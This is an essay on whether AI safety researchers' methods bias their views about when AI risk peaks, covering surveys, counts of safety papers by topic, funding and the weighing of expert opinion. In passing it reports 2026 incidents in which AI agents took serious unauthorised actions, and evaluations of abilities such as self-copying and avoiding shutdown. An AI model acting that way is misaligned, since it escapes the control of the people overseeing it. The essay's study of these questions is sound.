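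The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a much longer attempt. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting events). For eight weeks they read, debated and tried to find out why they disagreed. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Many participants said something other than the arguments had changed their views.

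The fact that 80 hours of argument hardly affected anyone doesn't show that influence is weak, because the participants spent those hours debating opponents. A new researcher spends years among colleagues who mostly agree with one another, and may depend on them for her salary and friendships. The institute also found that people in both groups expected to learn a lot from whether their peers changed their minds. This could be sensible deference to people who know more, but it could also spread a view through a subfield without any new evidence.

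The study also gives a reason to think that beliefs can determine methods. The worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics distrusted. A commenter on the study suggested that the worried group did this because of the position it was defending. Someone who doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe can point out that nothing like it has ever happened, but someone who expects an unprecedented event has to explain why the future will differ from the past, and can't do this with past examples alone. On this account, people who fear superintelligence would rely on theory even if they had no preference for it.

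The sceptics' forecasts don't fit a simple link between method and belief. They thought it 90 percent likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically important cognitive work by 2100, but almost ruled out a catastrophe by then. Over the next thousand years, they gave a 30 percent chance to a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI, such as a large fall in population, compared with 40 percent for the worried group. They expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future around 2450, while the worried group expected this around 2045. The question was about dates and not capabilities, but the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical argument, seem to have placed most of the danger long after AI reached human level.

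Even a single meeting can cause disputes about influence. A commenter on the 2026 survey complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared certain views, had given them memos by prominent members of the community, and had then polled them. The commenter thought this explained why so many wanted more work on humans using AI to seize power, a danger that several memos stressed. A defender of the survey replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, but admitted not having the full data. The organisers could check by comparing answers given before and after the memos went out. If early and late respondents gave the same answers, the invitations would be a better explanation than the memos.

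### People who don't fit the pattern

Hubinger is an experimentalist who expects the hardest part of alignment to come with systems smarter than humans. He has written that he would not expect developers to fail if alignment required only training away easily detected misbehaviour. Working on current models has evidently not led him to think they pose the main difficulty.

He also switched methods, from theory at MIRI to experiments at Anthropic. If method influenced belief very strongly, a few years of experiments should have weakened his concern about later systems. But he may have chosen experiments because he thought they would help with those systems, in which case he kept the same belief when he changed methods. His view about difficulty also doesn't show where he thinks the risk peaks.

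Christiano is an exception in the other direction. He founded the Alignment Research Center and is best known for theory, but he has long expected advanced AI to come from ordinary neural networks. About ten years ago he argued that a large network, combined with simple mechanisms for memory and attention, might match human thinking without any new insight into how intelligence works. He concluded that AI of this kind should probably be the largest focus of alignment research. At the time, many theorists hoped that a deeper understanding of intelligence would show people how to build AI and how to direct it.

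More recently, Christiano has written that many techniques for aligning current models will probably remain important as AI grows more powerful, and that it would be a huge mistake to think such incremental work doesn't help. He also sees a real chance that these techniques will break down while AI is rapidly improving itself, and thinks people underrate more fundamental research. He has therefore done theoretical work without committing himself to a picture of AI as an idealised agent. But which kind of AI will arrive first is a separate question from when the danger will peak, and we can't tell from his views on neural networks how he would divide the risk between *p* and *q*.

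Most other people who changed their work seem to have either kept their beliefs or changed them first. MIRI's leaders kept theirs when they turned to advocacy, and Garriga-Alonso changed his before he left AI safety. Neither case supports the idea that people's beliefs follow their jobs, although Garriga-Alonso might have become less worried because of what he saw at work.

All of these people are prominent enough that others have recorded their views, and prominent people may find it easier to disagree with their colleagues. A junior researcher who needs her supervisor's recommendation has more reason to conform. In the example, 20 of the 100 researchers disagree with their subfield, so a search for well-known dissenters should succeed whether the other 80 agree because of sorting or influence. The dissenters are good evidence that methods don't determine beliefs, but their cases can't show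 how often methods influence them.

### The 2026 incidents as a test

In 2026, AI companies' own agents took serious unauthorised actions. Researchers of every kind heard about these incidents at roughly the same time, so they are a useful test of how each group responds to evidence.

The incidents involved existing systems, so they bear most directly on *p*. Suppose a researcher thought such incidents had an 80 percent chance of happening if early systems are very dangerous and a 40 percent chance if they are not. The incidents should double her odds that early systems are very dangerous, which would raise a probability of 20 percent to 33 percent. A theorist who expected such incidents whether or not superintelligence would be lethal has no reason to change his estimate of *q*.

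It would be hard to judge anyone's reaction without knowing what they had expected. One person might reasonably become more worried because the agents misbehaved, and another less worried because the incidents would frighten companies into taking more care. An empirical researcher who says the incidents confirm an early peak in risk and a theorist who says they are a mild preview of what superintelligence will do may both be reasoning correctly from their own beliefs. Each could also be fitting the news to an existing view.

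It would be especially useful to ask the Forecasting Research Institute's participants again, because the institute recorded their expectations in 2023. Both sides agreed that their views would change depending on whether METR, which evaluates AI models, or a similar group found that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics wanted demonstrations like this rather than theoretical arguments. The incidents may not meet the exact terms of that question, but sceptics who meant what they said should have taken them seriously. Even so, the institute expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the two groups, so a small change in the sceptics' views wouldn't mean they were being stubborn.

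It is still unclear whether researchers' views moved. The 2026 survey of safety leaders took place in February, before that summer's incidents. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* describes a survey of national security experts by the Institute for Security and Technology, which also closed before the incidents the report mentions. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the report's lead author, said she was sure the incidents would have influenced the results. Her guess is about national security experts, so it can't show whether safety researchers changed their minds, or whether experimenters and theorists did so to different degrees.

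A follow-up to the February survey could fairly easily show which came first. The organisers would need to ask the same 59 people for separate estimates of *p* and *q* and for the kind of work they do. They have no earlier estimates of *p* and *q* for comparison, but they could at least see whether the total had changed more in one group than in the other. The new answers would also give them a baseline for the next incident, which they lacked for this one.

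## Estimating how far the field's research is distorted

One can count what researchers work on even if nobody asks them where they think the risk peaks. If they mostly study whatever is easiest, the field's people, money and papers should be divided unevenly among problems. Several people have measured parts of this division, but they sorted the work by topic or method rather than by the stage of AI development it might make safer, so their figures need a good deal of interpretation.

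### Papers at ten conferences

The largest count is in *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), which covers 69,290 papers that ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025. Silva and Oduro identified the safety papers and sorted them by topic to learn whether safety research addresses harm to Black people. They found no safety paper whose title or abstract named Black communities.

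A language model read each title and abstract and picked out 3,172 papers that might be about safety. In a second pass, a model kept the 2,182 papers in which safety was a main goal and gave each of them one primary topic.

| Primary topic | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming (attacking models to find their weaknesses) | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
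| Adversarial robustness | 127 | 5.8% |
| Safeguards | 124 | 5.7% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI that may outperform its supervisors) | 113 | 5.2% |
| Agent foundations (the theory of idealised agents) | 37 | 1.7% |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 0.6% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 | 0.5% |
| Control | 2 | 0.1% |
| All other topics | 173 | 7.9% |

Silva and Oduro also found that 93.8 percent of the safety papers relied on automated metrics, such as a model's score on a benchmark, compared with 68.5 percent of the ethics papers. One would expect a high figure for safety if researchers preferred problems on which they can measure progress, but some of the difference may come from what each conference accepts. Of the safety papers, 97 percent appeared at machine-learning and language conferences, where automated metrics are the usual evidence, while a third of the ethics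 papers appeared at conferences on ethics.

Only 37 papers in the table are about the theory that people associate with superintelligence, which seems to support Wentworth, but even fewer are about the topics most closely tied to early transformative AI. Control, scheming and dangerous-capability evaluations add up to 27 papers in six years. Silva and Oduro were surprised by how little of the published work deals with the catastrophic risks that the field uses to explain its importance. Most of the conference papers are about present-day models, and their results might help with early transformative AI, superintelligence, both or neither. If these researchers are choosing topics because they are tractable, they are leaving out much of what worries both sides of the dispute.

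The share of work that counts as late depends mainly on how one classifies interpretability. Agent foundations alone makes up 1.7 percent of the papers. Adding scalable oversight brings the late share to 6.9 percent, and adding interpretability brings it to 42 percent. The largest figure is certainly too generous, because many interpretability papers study small details of current models that may not matter for later ones. It isn't absurd, though, since even Wentworth has a fairly high opinion of interpretability.

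The count also leaves out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports, as well as the forum posts in which theorists often publish. Its labels are uncertain too. When a second language model repeated the work on a sample, the two models agreed 85 percent of the time on whether safety was central enough for a paper to be included, which is only moderate agreement after allowing for chance. One of the two authors reviewed these disagreements and sided with the original model in 29 of 34 cases. The main checks concerned which papers to include and how those papers treated race and social harm, so they are little help in judging how reliable the topic labels are.

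The totals mostly describe recent work, since about 85 percent of the papers date from the last two years. The conferences accepted 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025. Over that period, safety research moved from understanding models towards attacking and constraining language models. Researchers could have been moving towards easier problems, but they could equally have been responding to the arrival of language models that millions of people use.

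### A year's output, and the people behind it

Arb Research's review of technical AI safety in 2025 covers some of what the conferences miss. It lists about 800 papers, posts and other links from the year ending in November, sorted into about 70 research agendas. Control has 22 entries, compared with two in six years of conference papers. When the lists for individual companies are excluded, theory has 65 entries, or about 8 percent of the total, several times its share of the conference papers. Interpretability has about 26 percent and evaluations, including red-teaming, about 24 percent. These shares are approximate because some work appears under more than one agenda.

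The review is itself skewed toward visible work, as Arb Research admits. The reviewers tried to include early and obscure work but say they mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning things people can already write papers about. They spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. The review would probably miss a theorist who spent the year stuck on a hard problem, or somebody who had given up and left.

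The number of links also depends on how thoroughly the reviewers search. They listed about 300 in 2024 and about 800 in 2025, but they estimate that the field grows by around 20 percent a year. That growth would have added only about 60 links, so most of the increase probably came from better searching. A reader comparing the two reviews could therefore mistake better coverage of a topic for growth in research on it.

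The reviewers also guessed which of the classic alignment problems on Dalrymple's 2023 list each agenda would help with if it succeeded. The review's website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), lists 24 agendas under specifying human values and six under keeping an AI corrigible, meaning willing to let people correct it or shut it down. Counting agendas is a poor way to measure effort, because one may employ three people and another several hundred. The gap is therefore at most weak evidence that researchers neglect the later danger, since keeping an AI corrigible becomes harder as it grows more capable.

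Counts of people are even rougher. McAleese (2025), in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, estimates that there are about 600 full-time-equivalent workers in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical AI safety, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. By these estimates, the technical workforce doubled in three years but fell from three quarters of the field to just over half.

Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people work "in some sense" on an agenda it calls iterative alignment, which it describes as nudging models by optimising their output. If this estimate and McAleese's estimate of the number of technical researchers were both right and covered the same people, more than 80 percent of all technical researchers would work on this agenda, leaving fewer than 100 for everything else. That is hard to believe because the review lists many other agendas. Arb Research probably included company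 staff who train commercial models to behave well, and McAleese may have left many of them out.

How large iterative alignment looks also depends on whether we count people or papers. More people may work on it than on any other agenda, but it has only 18 entries in the review, about 2 percent of the total. The teams that do this work at AI companies don't need to publish it.

According to the review, the reasoning behind iterative alignment includes the assumptions that language models don't seem very dangerous, that progress is generally smooth, and that the relevant capabilities are harder to achieve than alignment. Someone who accepted all of these assumptions would estimate that *q* is low. But many of the 500 may never have considered them, since a company will pay them to improve its models whatever they think about superintelligence.

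Funding might be a better guide to priorities, because funders have to choose what to pay for. Arb Research records who funds many of the agendas but does not compile totals. It says most of the industry funds iterative alignment, while Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, supports many of the other agendas and paid for the review. It mentions budgets in the "tens of millions" for evaluations and red-teaming. Without comparable figures for theory or control, nobody can calculate each stage's share of the money.

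### Who works on alignment

In 2026 people argued publicly about how many researchers work on the later danger. *PSA*, a quick post prompted by meeting someone who assumed that a large fraction of the safety community was directly trying to work out how to align superintelligence, said that almost nobody was. It listed as exceptions the Alignment Research Center, probably a newly announced organisation called Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind, and some scattered people at universities or working independently. It described much of the rest of the community as doing less direct work, such as control, capability evaluations, policy and demonstrations.

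They added that this wasn't necessarily a mistake, and that neither of them worked on alignment either. After others objected, they called their original title unnecessarily provocative and changed it. They also said the rest of the community was working toward a future with aligned superintelligence, but less directly.

Christiano replied that a few hundred people probably do direct alignment work, which he called fewer than one might think but far from "almost nobody". He included people who study how to supervise capable models, how to interpret them, and how what they learn in training carries over to new situations. He said that if someone asked him for the best way to work on alignment, he might suggest building model organisms of misalignment. *PSA* says that research on understanding misalignment should perhaps count only partially.

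He agreed with them about the direction of the field. He says researchers have put much more effort into incremental improvements than into methods that would work at any level of capability, partly because many now plan to align slightly superhuman systems first and continue from there. He thinks machine-learning researchers, policymakers and the effective altruism community all predictably underrate the foundational work. Someone can therefore reject the claim that almost nobody works on alignment and still think the research is skewed toward incremental work.

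If "a few hundred" means 300, Christiano's definition covers half of McAleese's 600 technical researchers. *PSA* gives no total, but if its list came to 30 people, that would be 5 percent. Different definitions of alignment could produce this tenfold difference even if everyone agreed about who works on what.

The boundary is hard to draw consistently. One commenter asked why the list included the Alignment Research Center's speculative form of interpretability but left out people who build on current methods. It seemed to this commenter that the list disqualified researchers for any contact with frontier models. Another commenter suggested a possible reason but was unsure how far to believe it. The easiest ways to align a current model may work only because the model is weak, so people who set out to align current models will tend to choose methods that fail on stronger ones. If so, a researcher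 could sincerely work on alignment and still contribute little to making superintelligence safe.

Another commenter distinguished methods that would work for AI of any ability from methods that would work for the earliest superintelligences. The latter might be much easier to find, and would plausibly be enough if those systems had time to work out how to align their successors. On this view, incremental research addresses the earliest part of the later danger. A different commenter proposed the term "meta-alignment" for research that should help people solve alignment even though the researchers have no concrete plan for doing so, and put much of the work at Redwood Research and Anthropic in this category. The commenter worried that some of this work could be due to the streetlight effect, but saw reasonable arguments that it might eventually lead to real solutions.

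Something other than bias may also explain the decline of theory. Theorists had hoped to learn how to steer AI by understanding intelligence, and one commenter thinks this hope lost its basis when developers made rapid progress by adding computing power and data. Christiano pointed out that incremental work looks more exciting as AI improves, because the problems of real systems become more like the long-run problems that worry researchers. Sensible researchers might therefore have moved to experiments even if they had never cared about visible results.

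### Neglect that other scientists have measured

Researchers have measured a similar imbalance in genetics much more precisely. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) combined many databases to find out why biologists write so much about some human genes and so little about others. More than 90 percent of the papers were about fewer than 10 percent of the genes. The researchers could largely predict how many papers had been written about a gene from a small set of its chemical, physical and biological properties, along with what biologists knew about related genes in other species. Many of these properties affect how easy a gene is to study.

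The imbalance lasted long after better tools arrived. The roughly 16 percent of genes that scientists had written about by 1991 still accounted for about half of the literature in 2015. Stoeger and colleagues also found that doctoral students and postdocs who worked on little-known genes were about half as likely to later lead their own research groups. This resembles Wentworth's story about Alice and Bob, except that Stoeger and colleagues counted real researchers in Alice's position. The finding doesn't prove that the choice of gene harmed their careers, since the people who chose little-known genes may have differed from the others to begin with.

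AI safety researchers can't apply these figures directly to their own field. Biologists have a nearly complete list of human genes and can scan whole genomes for links to disease without first deciding which genes are interesting, so they can find genes that seem important but that hardly anyone studies. AI safety researchers have no complete list of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe and no comparable way to measure how dangerous each one is, so even when they can show that few people study a problem, they have to rely on argument to establish that it matters.

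The genetics study also records only what scientists chose to study, so the imbalance doesn't show that they had the equivalent of tractability bias.

*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* offers better evidence of cause and effect, because its experimenters controlled what participants knew. They found that revealing one enticing project reduced breakthroughs. Something similar could happen in AI safety if an early success with one method drew people away from looking for better ones. But the experimenters set every project's value in advance, so they could tell when participants had missed the best one. AI safety researchers may never find out what the projects they ignored were worth. The size of the effect in the experiment is therefore no guide to its size in AI safety, although the result makes it more plausible that a field can do worse after learning something true.

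### What a lopsided portfolio would cost

Measurements from other fields can't substitute for one from this field, so the best available approach is to calculate the loss from a given imbalance under explicit assumptions. The inputs below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

Assume that each doubling of the work on a problem buys the same amount of progress, so that going from 10 researchers to 20 helps as much as going from 100 to 200. Economists call these logarithmic returns. If a share *x* of all work goes to early systems and the rest to superintelligence, the benefit of the whole portfolio is, apart from a constant,

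*a* ln *x* + *b* ln(1 − *x*).

Here *a* is the early danger's importance multiplied by its tractability, and *b* is the same product for the late danger. Importance is a danger's share of the total risk, ignoring the extra weight that the two-stage survival model gives to the later stage. Tractability is how much progress doubling the work produces.

A little more early work adds benefit at the rate *a*/*x*, and a little more late work at the rate *b*/(1 − *x*). If one rate is higher, moving a researcher to that side increases the total benefit. The best split makes the rates equal, which happens when *x* = *a*/(*a* + *b*). Each problem should therefore get a share of the work proportional to its importance times its tractability.

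If 70 percent of the risk is late, 90 percent of the work is early, and the two problems are equally tractable, then the best early share is 30 percent. At the 90/10 split, the early rate is 0.3/0.9, or about 0.33, and the late rate is 0.7/0.1, or 7. One more researcher would do 21 times as much good on the late problem as on the early one.

Moving to the best split would cut early work to a third of its present size and multiply late work by seven. Weighting the two changes by 0.3 and 0.7 gives (1/3)^0.3 × 7^0.7, or about 2.8. The field would then do as much good as it would with the old split and 2.8 times as many people. In a field of 600 people, about 214, ideally divided, could do as much good as all 600 do now, so the present split wastes 64 percent of the budget.

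This result depends heavily on tractability. If early work is four times as tractable, *a* rises from 0.3 to 1.2 while *b* stays at 0.7, and the best share for early work is 1.2/1.9, or 63 percent. Moving from 90 percent to 63 percent would cut early work to about 0.70 times its present size and multiply late work by about 3.7. With weights of 0.63 and 0.37, the gain is a factor of about 1.29, so the present split wastes 23 percent of the budget. Early work would have to be 21 times as tractable for 90 percent to be the right share.

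The result depends just as much on which work counts as late. The next table varies how the conference papers are classified and keeps the assumption that 70 percent of the risk is late.

| Work that counts as late | Late share of work | Waste if equally tractable | Waste if early work is four times as tractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations only | 1.7% | 89% | 57% |
| Illustrative split | 10% | 64% | 23% |
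| Agent foundations, scalable oversight and interpretability | 42% | 15% | under 1% |

The same set of papers could thus be a very poor allocation of work or close to ideal. The top row partly reflects the formula, since with logarithmic returns the waste approaches 100 percent as either share of the work approaches zero. A neglected problem might still get some attention from people working on something else. Even without the top row, a person's view of interpretability affects the answer more than most disagreements about who is biased.

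Someone who thinks the risk peaks early will reach a different conclusion from the same split. If only 30 percent of the risk is late and 90 percent of the work is early, the waste is 14 percent when early and late problems are equally tractable. If early problems are four times as tractable, the best share for early work is 90 percent, and the field wastes almost nothing. People can't use the split as evidence of distortion without first taking a position on where the risk peaks.

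The formula also assumes that early work doesn't help with the later stage, which Christiano and Shlegeris would dispute. In the case where 70 percent of the risk is late and the problems are equally tractable, the waste falls from 64 percent to 46 percent if each unit of early work also counts as a tenth of a unit of late work, and to 20 percent if it counts as three tenths. A moderate amount of carry-over matters about as much as a fourfold difference in tractability. Wentworth expects much less carry-over, so his estimate would stay closer to 64 percent.

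The formula also assumes that researchers are interchangeable. An engineer who is excellent at testing language models may be a mediocre mathematician, and moving her to theory would then achieve less than the formula predicts. The field could change its mix of research by recruiting different people, but that takes years. Until then, the ideal split would be unavailable, so the waste would be smaller than these figures suggest.

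The figures measure the waste from a bad division of work, whatever its cause, and tractability bias is only one possible cause. Researchers who think 70 percent of the risk is early, and that early work is four times as tractable as late work, would put 90 percent of the work into the early part. If they were right about tractability, but ease of study had misled them about the risk and 70 percent of it was really late, their bias would waste 23 percent of the field's budget. Other researchers might know that 70 percent of the risk was late and still end up with the same split because funders reward visible results. The waste would be the same, but correcting beliefs about the risk would not reduce it.

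## Correcting an expert estimate or a research budget for the bias

Suspecting that a researcher fears early systems because they are easy to study is a reason to give her opinion less weight, but not a reason to think she is wrong. Rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from is what logicians call the genetic fallacy. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, points out that even a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is right half the time. A belief's source counts against it only if that source is wrong more often than right, and Klement thinks such sources are rare.

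Suppose a reader thinks an early and a late peak in risk are equally likely, until an expert's opinion raises her probability of an early peak to 75 percent. If she then learns that the expert would have given the same opinion whether the peak was early or late, she should return to 50 percent. Dropping to 25 percent would treat the expert's opinion as evidence for a late peak.

The origin of a belief matters most when people can't check the reasoning themselves. *The Genetic Fallacy* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. People who can't work through the possible continuations trust its move because they understand how it searches for one. A reader can check part of Wentworth's argument about slop, since it's obvious that people who can't recognise bad alignment research may end up relying on it. How often they would fail to recognise it is a matter of judgement, and a reader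 who takes Wentworth's word for that should ask what might have shaped his view.

Anyone correcting an expert's estimate for tractability bias should also check the expert's critics and herself for bias. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) discusses the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who chose Oxford over Harvard for graduate school in 1961. He later realised that Oxford philosophers of his generation tended to accept a distinction in the philosophy of language that Harvard philosophers tended to reject, although both groups knew the same arguments. Vavova argues that a discovery like this is sometimes evidence of error, so Cohen couldn't simply assume that he had been lucky in his choice of university. A theorist who accuses experimenters of tractability bias is in a similar position if a few years in a laboratory would have changed his mind.

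Discounting only one side can be worse than not discounting at all. Suppose ten empirical researchers favour an early peak and ten equally reliable theorists favour a late one. If their opinions are independent, they cancel out. A reader who ignores only the theorists because she thinks they are biased will become far too confident of an early peak.

### How much weight to give each opinion

Discounting an expert's opinion properly requires estimating how likely the expert would be to give it if it were true and if it were false. Suppose empirical researchers say "early" 80 percent of the time if the peak is early and 60 percent of the time if it is late, while theorists say "early" 40 percent of the time if it is early and 20 percent if it is late. An empirical researcher who says "early" multiplies the odds of an early peak by 0.8/0.6, or 1.33, raising a reader's probability from 50 percent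 to 57 percent. A theorist who says the same multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.2, or 2, raising it from 50 percent to 67 percent.

| Expert | Says "early" if the peak is early | Says "early" if it is late | Reader's probability of an early peak after "early" | Reader's probability of a late peak after "late" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical researcher | 80% | 60% | 57% | 67% |
| Theorist | 40% | 20% | 67% | 57% |
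| Neutral expert | 60% | 40% | 60% | 60% |

An opinion that goes against the expert's own method therefore counts for more, sometimes for more than a neutral expert's. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, makes a similar point about foreign policy. When an adviser known to favour a policy recommends against it, a leader learns something that a neutral adviser could not have told her.

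This works only if the expert's bias runs the other way. Hubinger may have formed his worry about later systems as a theorist at MIRI, so a reader shouldn't automatically give it the larger weight just because it seems to go against his experimental method. Someone known for disagreeing with colleagues may also have an incentive to keep doing so.

The percentages in the table are invented, and it would be hard to replace them with real ones. Medicine has some relevant data. In a study cited in Goldman's *Experts* (2001), 38 percent of published reports on new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions when nonprofit organisations sponsored them, compared with 5 percent when drug companies did. Even this gap might partly reflect which drugs the companies chose to test. For AI, nobody has a set of past cases in which the true peak of risk is known. Goldman thinks an expert's track record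 may be the best evidence a layperson can get, so the nearest substitute is probably researchers' record of predicting smaller things, such as whether a safeguard would still work on the next generation of models.

If an expert gives numbers, a reader can correct *p* and *q* separately. Suppose an empirical researcher puts both at 20 percent, so that early systems account for 56 percent of the total risk. A reader who thinks convenience has doubled the researcher's odds for *p* would halve them, from 1 to 4 down to 1 to 8, which makes *p* about 11 percent. The early share falls to 38 percent, so later systems now account for most of the risk. If a theorist instead puts *p* at 10 percent and *q* at 60, halving the odds for *q* reduces it to 43 percent, but the early share rises only from 16 percent to 21. Correcting for a moderate bias can therefore reverse a close judgement, but such a bias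 isn't enough to explain a strong disagreement with an expert.

### Why counting heads misleads

Suppose a reader asks ten empirical researchers whether the risk peaks early or late, and seven say early. With the percentages in the table, the seven "early" answers multiply the odds of an early peak by about 7.5, and the three "late" answers divide them by 8. Her probability of an early peak falls slightly, from 50 to 48 percent. Seven "early" answers are almost uninformative because she should expect eight on average if the risk peaks early and six if it peaks late.

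The mix of experts matters too. In a field with four empirical researchers for every theorist, 72 percent of people would say "early" if the peak were early and 52 percent would if it were late, so a majority would favour an early peak either way. Attrition could distort the count further, since people who have left the field are no longer counted.

These calculations assume that people form their opinions independently. Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once a novice knows the guru's opinion, she learns nothing from the followers' opinions, however many followers there are. Goldman shows that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if the second expert is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. A reader who starts at even odds should move to 95 percent if ten empirical researchers independently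 say "early", but only to 57 percent if nine of them are repeating the tenth.

An expert's agreement can add evidence even if she isn't completely independent. Goldman notes that an expert can learn of an argument from a colleague, look for objections the colleague missed, and agree only after answering them. A junior researcher's agreement with her supervisor's case for a late peak adds some evidence if she has tried hard to refute it, but little if she has only absorbed it. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but he disputes Goldman's general principle about experts who are not independent and says Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption.

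A reader can ask experts for their reasons and count the different ones. If five researchers cite the same experiment, she has one experiment to evaluate and five opinions about what it means. Watching them argue may also help. Goldman suggests that an expert who keeps answering objections that her opponent can't answer probably knows more, even if the listener can't judge the answers. He warns that a smooth debater can give the same impression without knowing more.

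### Checks a researcher can make

A researcher who wants to avoid the bias could write down her estimates of *p* and *q* before she considers what she might work on. This is easiest for a newcomer, because someone with ten years' experience of a method can't forget what it is good for. But she can still estimate the risks before she looks at a grant call or a list of open projects, and explain any later changes to her estimates.

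She could also ask whether her estimates would change if her method worked on different systems. Suppose she tests current models for hidden aims and puts *p* at 20 percent. She can imagine that her tests had stopped working on current models but would work well on superintelligence. She should keep the results she already has fixed, since they would still be evidence. If she still feels inclined to lower *p*, convenience has probably influenced her estimate. But people are not very good at imagining what they would have believed in other circumstances, so a colleague who knows the same results but uses a different method might be a better check.

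As another check, she can name a result that would change where she places the peak and say how much it would change her estimates. She might put *q* at 40 percent and say she would lower it to 25 if today's safeguards kept working through two more generations of models. If she thinks that has an even chance of happening, she should expect to raise *q* to 55 percent if the safeguards fail. If she would raise it only to 45, the average of her two possible future estimates is 35 percent, so she should already be at 35. A theorist who says that good results would hardly reassure him but bad ones would greatly alarm him can do the same calculation, and may find that his estimates are inconsistent.

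Researchers can also guard against choosing work merely because it is easy. *Focus on the Hardest Part First* describes a plan that needs solutions to three problems, A, B and C, where C may be impossible. If a researcher can't solve C, her work on A will be wasted, but she may be tempted to start with A because it is manageable and gives constant feedback.

Leaving B aside, suppose A takes two years and has a 90 percent chance of success, while C takes one year and has a 10 percent chance. The plan has a 9 percent chance of working in either order. If she starts with A, she will spend 2.9 years on average, because she will usually go on to C. If she starts with C, she will usually find out after a year that the plan has failed, and will spend 1.2 years on average. She can use the time she saves on another plan.

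Commenters on the essay objected that C may not be solvable, or that nobody may yet have a reasonable way to work on it. One suggested asking whether there is any reason to expect a solution, whether most of the value is available without one, and whether it is easy to check that work on A and B would be useful. The essayist thought partial solutions wouldn't be worth much in alignment, because a system would still kill everyone if its makers had solved only 90 percent of the problem. The commenter doubted this and thought work on A and B would probably do some good even if nobody ever solved C.

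Another objection was that solving easier versions of a problem builds the tools for the hard one. The essay allows for this. In the example, starting with A is better if solving it raises the chance of solving C from 10 percent to more than about 24 percent. If the chance rose to 30 percent, starting with A would give a 27 percent chance of success in 2.9 years, or 9.3 percentage points per year of work, compared with 7.5 for starting with C.

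The example also assumes that a year of work shows whether C is solvable. If nobody knows how to begin, she may learn nothing from the year. She might do better to spend a few weeks trying to turn C into a question she can investigate, and then choose an easier problem that would help with whatever stopped her. She should write down how she expects the easier problem to help, so she can later tell whether it did.

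### What funders could change

One of Wentworth's critics thinks that bad incentives cause more harmful streetlighting than a lack of skill does, since skilled people respond to incentives too. The critic suggests that funders invest in making the hard problems easier to study, and reward people who at least try to make plans that would work for superintelligence. Funders could also reward researchers who assess whether other people's work will help once there is superintelligence, support workshops for progress that conferences wouldn't recognise, and pay more to people whose results are hard to see.

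Making hard problems easier to study is the most attractive of these proposals, because it would let researchers keep their preference for tractable work. For example, a funder might pay for a set of test cases in which weak models supervise stronger ones, and many people who would never have tackled the general problem could then work on the test cases. But the test cases might leave out whatever made the problem hard, as Carol's method would if it assumed accurate sensors. So the funder should also pay someone to look for methods that pass the tests but would fail on a stronger system.

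Rewarding plans that are meant to scale is harder, since applicants can easily add a few paragraphs about superintelligence to proposals for work they were going to do anyway. A funder could ask each applicant which step of the plan would fail first as models became more capable, and have independent critics examine the answer. But the critics will have methods of their own, and a panel made up only of theorists or only of experimenters might reject every plan that relied on the other group's methods.

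Funders who support work without quick results can't easily tell slow progress from none. Suppose one in ten people working on a very hard problem is making real progress, and that after two years 80 percent of those people have no results to show, compared with 95 percent of everyone else. An empty record then lowers the chance that someone is making progress only from 10 percent to about 9. If the funder drops everyone with an empty record, about 31 percent of those who remain will be making progress, but four out of five people who were making progress will have lost their grants. If it keeps everyone, nine in ten grants will go to people who aren't making progress.

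Neither policy is obviously right, and the choice depends on how valuable a success would be. Ten people at $150,000 a year each would cost $7.5 million over five years, and on these assumptions one of them would be making progress. The money would be well spent if that progress substantially reduced *q*, but wasted if it led only to another unsolved problem.

The funder can learn more by asking what people have ruled out and why. Alice, in Wentworth's story, could have written down why her problem was hard, which would help a reviewer distinguish her from somebody who had wandered between ideas. But a clever person can write a convincing account of a wasted year, and paying a premium for work nobody can evaluate would encourage obscurity. It might be safer to set aside a fixed part of the budget for long grants at ordinary salaries.

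Suppose a funder is dividing a budget between early and late work, which she considers equally tractable, but is unsure whether 70 percent of the risk is early or 70 percent is late. If each doubling of effort produces equal progress, she should divide the budget in proportion to the share of risk she expects at each stage. At even odds, half the money goes to early work. If an empirical researcher's opinion moves her to 57 percent for the early view, the early share of the budget rises to 53 percent. If a theorist's opinion moves her to 67 percent, it rises to 57 percent. Misjudging one expert's bias would therefore distort the budget only slightly, but misjudging how independent ten experts are could distort it a lot.

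### When stubborn researchers help the group

Even if funders and researchers corrected all their beliefs, it might be a mistake for everyone to pursue the approach that looked best. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs, or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that the photographs give each chemist a better chance, so they all use them, but only model-building would have worked.

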